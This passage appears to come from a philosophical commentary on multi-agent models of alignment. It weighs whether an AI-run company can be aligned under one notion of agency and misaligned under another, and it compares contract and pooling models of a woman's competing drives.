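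The writers apply this to a company run entirely by AI systems. An economist might find that it obeys market regulations and serves its shareholders, while someone who studies cooperation might find that it is helping start a dangerous race with its competitors. They conclude that the company could be aligned as one kind of agent and misaligned as another. But we could also call it one agent that meets some standards and fails others, so the example doesn't show that we need incompatible notions of agency.

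Keeping several notions makes more sense when they answer different questions. We can use a contract model to work out what the woman's drives would agree to in advance, and the pool to work out how often she would choose each option if the drives simply combined their preferences. But the two can't both be right about what she will do on the same Saturday, because the contract model gives the compromise a probability of 1 and the pool gives it about 0.50. Keeping both therefore requires specifying when each applies. For example, the contract model might apply only when the drives can foresee a conflict and hold each other to a promise.
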